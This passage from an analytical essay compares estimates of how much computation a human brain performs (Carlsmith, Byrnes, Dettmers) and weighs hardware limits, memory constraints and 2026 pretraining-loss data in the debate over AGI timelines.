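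An imitation of a simulated neuron can only be as realistic as the simulation. Neuroscientists do not know how closely the detailed simulation follows a real cell, because they cannot record from all of a living neuron's synapses and dendrites at once. Beniaguev and colleagues also tested their simulation with random inputs, which may differ from those a neuron receives in a working brain.

More recent work examines what a complicated neuron contributes to a network. Deistler and colleagues used Jaxley to train detailed neurons on a vision task, but this does not show that the task requires such neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* describes a more informative design, in which the experimenters build networks of Expressive Leaky Memory neurons and vary the number of memory units in each neuron separately from the number of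 neurons. As the title states, the value of matching each neuron's inputs to the layout of the senses depends on how expressive the neurons are. Some complexity within a neuron therefore affects what a network can do, but a handful of memory units is simple compared with the proteins and genes on Dettmers's list.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how much computation would match the brain's abilities:

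- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to go from 10^9 calculations per second for the retina to 10^14 for the brain.
- The limit method divides the brain's energy use by the Landauer limit, as Dirk Bruere did. Anders Sandberg's version gives a ceiling of about 2×10^22 operations per second.
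- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The group AI Impacts used it to get 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which he thinks plausibly puts the requirement between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Overall, he thinks 10^15 is probably enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 per cent. He warns that the science is far from settled and that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures.

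Carlsmith also asks a different question from Dettmers. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one. That count does not give the smallest number that would work, which Dettmers needs.

The mechanistic estimate starts with the number of spikes that cross synapses each second. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15. In the simplest model, each spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can do with one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike in case the details matter, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He allows a similar range for computing when each neuron fires, and thinks 1 to 100 operations per spike would probably cover learning too.

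He then considers much of the biology on Dettmers's list, and guesses that it would not add much:

- **Neuropeptides.** These signalling molecules diffuse slowly and usually affect whole groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of them.
- **Gene activity.** Biologists call a gene's response rapid when it takes minutes.
- **Glia.** The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each took as much computation as a neuron, the total would roughly double at most. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.
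- **Electrical synapses.** These are fast, and a simulation might have to update them every millisecond, whereas an ordinary synapse might need an update only once a second. To avoid dominating the total, they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to consider them minor.

The argument from slowness is good but not conclusive. Carlsmith notes that even if a synapse changes slowly, a simulation may have to update the variables behind the change many times a second, which is why learning is one of his largest uncertainties. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. That is far above his preferred figure but at most a thousandth of Dettmers's.

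### Byrnes's ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s

Byrnes had no estimate of his own in 2021, but by 2023 he had made one by adjusting Carlsmith's mechanistic method. He estimated how much compute it would take to run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, after people had spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient.

First he narrowed the count of spikes. He thought 10^14 synapses a much better guess than 10^15, tracing the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that treated all neurons like the large ones in the cortex. Keeping Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spike per second leaves 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. He then allowed one operation for each:

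10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 operation = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

Byrnes defends the single operation by citing a paper that describes the synapses and dendritic spikes of pyramidal neurons as doing little more than logical ANDs and ORs, which would take much less than one floating-point operation per spike. He treats the paper as only suggestive because he strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too.

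Byrnes's calculator argument is that programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could run them directly instead of simulating neurons. He thinks this would reduce the computation by "maybe a factor of 100", but adds, "I'm stating this without justification". Dividing the range above by 100 would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, though he does not offer that as his estimate. He cites the expected saving as a reason to call 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". That rate is also about what a single high-end gaming graphics card could do at the time.

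The ceiling is about 10 million times lower than Dettmers's figure and allows each neuron roughly 1,200 operations per second.

Whether Byrnes's ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s is conservative depends on the hundredfold saving. Carlsmith separately counts the computation needed to work out when a neuron fires, but Byrnes does not. With the Izhikevich model, which Carlsmith considers a decent default, that step takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times the ceiling. Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 operations per spike would raise Byrnes's range to between 10^15 and 10^16. A hundredfold saving would bring all these figures back to 10^14 or below. Without it, 10^14 is a reasonable low estimate for simulating the brain's neurons, but not an upper bound.

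Byrnes's own main concern is that researchers might miss an algorithmic principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with larger machines. An AGI built that way could need far more than 10^14 FLOP/s even if his estimate for the brain is correct.

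## Hardware limits and Byrnes's reasoning about timelines

Dettmers's third premise is about how large those machines can get. He defended it in 2015, around 2020 and in 2025, with a different argument each time. Byrnes has never addressed the physics of these limits. By 2023 he thought AGI would need so little computing power to run that they would hardly matter.

### The forecast of 2015

The usual ranking of supercomputers relies on LINPACK, a benchmark of dense matrix arithmetic. Dettmers thought LINPACK overrated machines with fast processors and slow networks, so he used HPCG, a newer benchmark that makes processors exchange more data. The Tianhe-2 reached 0.58×10^15 FLOP/s on HPCG, which would have to double about 21 times to reach 10^21. Dettmers calculated that this would happen in 2037 under Moore's law, in 2053 with the 1.8-year doubling time of the previous 60 years, or in 2078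 with a doubling time of three years. He favoured 2078 because network bandwidth doubled about every three years and he expected it to become the bottleneck.

The first date is odd because it implies that speed doubles every year. Moore's law usually means a doubling every two years, which would give about 2057.

All of these dates fall within this century, but Dettmers concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100. He argued that deep learning strains networks even more than HPCG does, and that 10^21 was only a lower bound. He also doubted that growth would continue, because chip factories already cost $9 billion each and he expected transistors to shrink to a handful of atoms by about 2025.

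If the brain figure is 50,000 times too high, as Byrnes's objections imply, the Tianhe-2's speed has to double only about five times, which changes the forecast a great deal. Neither Byrnes nor Dettmers did this calculation.

| Time per doubling | Year for 10^21 FLOP/s | Year for 2×10^16 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 2037 | 2021 |
| 1.8 years | 2053 | 2025 |
| 3 years | 2078 | 2031 |

With Carlsmith's preferred 10^15, less than one doubling would have been enough. The Tianhe-2 had already passed Byrnes's later ceiling of 10^14.

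Dettmers called electricity the biggest hurdle, citing the 24 megawatts used by the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected AI companies to complete one-gigawatt campuses in 2026, with about 40 times as much power.

A good GPU from 2022 could peak at about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so such a company with 100,000 of them could reach a peak of about 10^20, a tenth of Dettmers's figure. Large training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of peak, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), so the practical speed would be about 2×10^19. That is a fiftieth of Dettmers's figure but nearly 1,000 times the reduced one. Newer GPUs would do better. These speeds are not directly comparable with the Tianhe-2's, because HPCG uses high-precision numbers, but neural networks work well at low precision, as Dettmers's research on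 quantization helped to show.

### "Physically impossible"

In a LessWrong comment from about 2020, posted as tim_dettmers, Dettmers listed physical limits on hardware but gave no dates for reaching 10^21. Engineers cannot build structures smaller than atoms. A given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and lasers print more defects as structures shrink. Light travels only so far in a second, and the fast memory on a chip does not speed up in proportion to its size. He expected hardware to reach all these limits "within a couple of years" and thought a further hundredfold increase in capability was realistic.

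He also didn't think companies could get around this by connecting more chips. He wrote that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time because the GPUs spent so long communicating with each other. He allowed another one or two orders of magnitude for networks that scale better, such as mixtures of experts, in which each input passes through only part of the network.

His one exception was quantum computing. He thought that if error correction scaled well enough, quantum computers could overtake classical ones in 2035 and might make AGI possible soon after. Otherwise he put the probability of AGI at zero.

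Much of this pessimism comes from his requirement that an AGI make no "silly" mistakes. He wrote that he would largely agree with another forecaster in the thread if an AGI could make some of these mistakes and only had to solve problems better than humans on average. So he was not claiming that physics rules out machines that outperform people at most problems.

Readers of Byrnes's post did discuss these limits. One noted that machines capable of 10^18 FLOP/s already existed, so Dettmers was ruling out a further thousandfold increase for a century or forever. The reader added that people had often wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law, and that manufacturers could keep making chips cheaper even if the chips stopped improving. The point about cost is good because most of Dettmers's limits apply to a single chip and don't stop anyone from buying more.

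Another reader calculated that a million analog chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would together perform 10^21. The reader's example was a start-up's chip with about a third of that per-chip speed, and the leading supercomputer of the day already had almost 159,000 processors. But the calculation leaves out Dettmers's argument about networking. A million chips would reach the combined speed only if they spent little time waiting for one another.

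### The argument of December 2025

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues from the limits of hardware rather than from his figure for the brain. A processor has to bring data together before it can compute with it. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed for arithmetic, but he says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is why the larger memories on a chip, which are further from the processor core, are slower than the small ones, although manufacturers build both with the same technology. He says a company could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but its memory could not deliver data fast enough to use them.

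Dettmers thinks GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have made one-time changes, such as adding dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, using faster memory, and reducing the number of bits per number to 16, then 8, then 4. He expects improvements in how companies connect GPUs within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

This matters because, in his view, each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better GPUs used to offset the extra cost. Now developers have to pay it, and he expects "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" before further improvement becomes physically infeasible. He also rejects runaway self-improvement, because a superintelligence would need exponentially more resources too.

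Without the brain figure, though, the argument is incomplete. In 2015 Dettmers could say how far hardware fell short because he used that figure as the target. A hardware limit rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computation than the limit allows, and he no longer says how much it needs.

He relies instead on a broader definition, in which an AGI must also do physical work. He expects robots to have a limited impact because data from the physical world costs too much to collect and many of the remaining tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth automating. But a robot that sews sleeves could be possible to build even if it would not pay for itself.

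Dettmers thinks today's AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text. He also said that AI had written over 95 per cent of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

Dan Fu, who leads research on GPU software at Together AI, replied within a week that existing hardware still had plenty of unused capacity. According to Together AI's summary, he cited 20 per cent utilisation in training and single-digit percentages when companies run finished models. He also argued that models are a lagging indicator, because those in use had been trained on older chips and the newest clusters had yet to show their effect. The two men debated their essays in January 2026 on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast.

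Fu's figures are a good reason to expect more than Dettmers allows, but they don't remove his limit. Going from 20 per cent utilisation to 100 would speed up training fivefold, or a little over two doublings, but this could happen only once. In the comments on the essay, Dirk Bruere objected that Dettmers had ignored analog hardware such as memristors, which promise far greater efficiency. Bruere also suggested elder care as valuable work for robots.

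### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released data that bear on whether scaling is running out. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka stated the obvious conclusion in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows from Anthropic's own curve that its loss has also been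 falling.

The sudden change in slope may exaggerate the underlying trend. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, so much of the acceleration is catching up. Kaplan points out that loss also leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on broader measures of ability sped up earlier, around when reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR tests that also point to fast progress in the skills used for AI research.

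This is strong evidence against what Dettmers wrote around 2020, when he expected models not to "improve much further" once hardware hit its limits within a couple of years. It also counts against his suggestion in 2025 that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. It does not refute his latest forecast, because he allowed one or two more years of scaling, which runs to the end of 2027, and because loss on computer code does not measure progress on physical work. A faster fall in loss also does not show that GPUs are improving, since better algorithms and larger budgets would have the same effect.

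### AGI on a gaming PC

In 2021 Byrnes said he had no opinion on how much computation a brain simulation would take. By January 2023, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run human-level AGI at human speed. He estimated an 85 per cent chance that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both forecasts allow about three years to make the algorithm efficient.

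The RTX 4090 performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, close to Byrnes's ceiling of 10^14. The median estimate from forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was then 3×10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his ceiling. Byrnes guessed that the forecasters were assuming no important improvements in algorithms, or that a huge language model could meet their lower bar for AGI by brute force.

If Byrnes is right, the limits on future chips don't stop anyone from running an AGI, because the hardware is already on sale. He argues in a footnote that this matters even if chips never improve again and his estimate of the computation needed is ten times too low. In 2023 a customer could still rent eight linked GPUs for under $10 an hour, and he thinks unlimited AGIs as capable as John von Neumann at that price would transform the world. So he can accept everything Dettmers says about atoms, heat and memory and still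 reject Dettmers's conclusion.

### Memory and sparse operations

Besides computing fast enough, the card has to store what the AGI knows and read it quickly. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He reasoned that GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes and that it knew perhaps 100 times as much as any person about the kinds of thing it had learned, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. One person's knowledge of those things would then take about one gigabyte. He thought it occupied roughly a tenth of the cortex, so he multiplied by ten. As a check, he noted that storing 100 bits a second for 25 years also comes to 10 gigabytes.

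The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes from its memory each second, enough to go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times. Byrnes doubted that thinking requires even that, since people often need a hint to remember something, which suggests that most of their knowledge is inactive at any moment.

His estimate is about a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. One commenter objected that he was assuming his conclusion, because the hard question is how much capacity human-level language takes, and he had taken for granted that GPT-3 had more than enough.

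Another commenter accepted the figure of 10^14 synaptic signals per second but denied that a GPU could process them at its advertised speed. GPUs reach that speed only on dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse. To represent them with dense blocks, a GPU would have to process about ten times as many synapses, most of them zeros, 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. If it skipped the zeros, it would have to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. The commenter added that compressing the brain's knowledge would not help, because compressed information generally takes more computation to use.

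In reply, Byrnes guessed that the language areas of the cortex perform 3×10^12 operations in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought, while GPT-3 needs about 3×10^11 for something vaguely similar. If the brain used its huge number of synapses to save computation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3, but by this estimate it needs ten times as many. The commenter recalculated with different assumptions and found the two roughly equal, and added that GPT-3 is also limited by memory speed when it runs on a GPU. Byrnes gave a stronger answer to someone else, similar to his calculator argument. He said that if 100 neurons together do one simple job, a program can do that job directly. This would greatly reduce the traffic to memory, but it depends on understanding what the neurons do.

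In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. He raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also said he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. He now thought most of that capacity might hold weakly held guesses about the world, nearly all of them false, kept in case evidence for one of them built up.

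He kept his forecasts of 75 and 85 per cent, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. His forecast for the gaming PC seems too high. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second.

However, who is right about the gaming PC hardly matters for Dettmers's argument. Even the most demanding estimate in the discussion was 960 data-centre GPUs, about a hundredth of a 100,000-GPU cluster, at a price of perhaps $50 million. It came from a computer engineer who counted one byte per synapse and called that much hardware "a drop in the bucket" for an AI company.

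### Running, training and discovering an AGI

All these figures are for the compute needed to run a system, and hardware could still be the obstacle to training one. Byrnes notes that a 20-year-old engineer's brain has already done about 20 times as much computation as it does in one year of work. At 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years is about 6×10^22 operations. A thousand RTX 4090s could do that in about a week, provided the work could be divided among them and the training experience supplied fast enough.

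But he also cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for a ratio of "several hundred million" in AI, apparently extrapolated from large language models. For an AGI that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a ratio of 300 million would mean about 10^30 operations, which would take the cluster of 100,000 GPUs described above about 1,500 years. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference between the two ratios. He thinks it matters little for regulation, because trained models will leak anyway. It matters a lot for Dettmers's premise, though, because if training an AGI were anything like that inefficient, the limits on chips and networks could delay it for a very long time, no matter how little compute it needed to run afterwards.

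Even if training an AGI were cheap, someone would first have to find the algorithm, and estimates of the brain's computation can't be used to predict when that will happen. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, the Tianhe-2 could have run an AGI in 2015 had anyone known how to build one. A low compute requirement matters more after the discovery, because people could run the algorithm almost immediately on hardware they already own. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could plausibly find it first.

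He returned to this scenario in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*, subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement". He does not expect large language models to scale to AGI and thinks a more brain-like approach will reach it. In his 2024 corrections he had called continuous learning, in which a system keeps updating itself while in use, "absolutely critical for real AGI". According to one reader's later summary, he thinks a system trained by imitation will not become a continual learner, and nobody can predict how long overcoming this will take.

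Others disagree about whether cheap computation is evidence about timing. In a LessWrong discussion of such a new approach, one commenter saw no compelling reason to expect it within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if the brain has one. Another replied that a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more people could then afford to experiment at that scale, so the second commenter gave AGI around a 20 per cent chance within a decade even if progress in language models stalled. Cheaper experiments make a discovery more likely, but how much more likely depends on how close researchers already are, which neither commenter could know.

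Recent results also cast doubt on Byrnes's view of language models. In 2023 he was "quite confident" that an AGI as good at science as von Neumann would require important new ideas. According to gw, the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, was probably OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or a closely related model. Solving one problem is much less than von Neumann did in his career, and it does not show that the model can keep learning as he did. But it is the kind of work Byrnes had in mind when he chose that standard. If language models do meet it, AGI could come sooner than he expects and need far more computing power than a gaming PC has.
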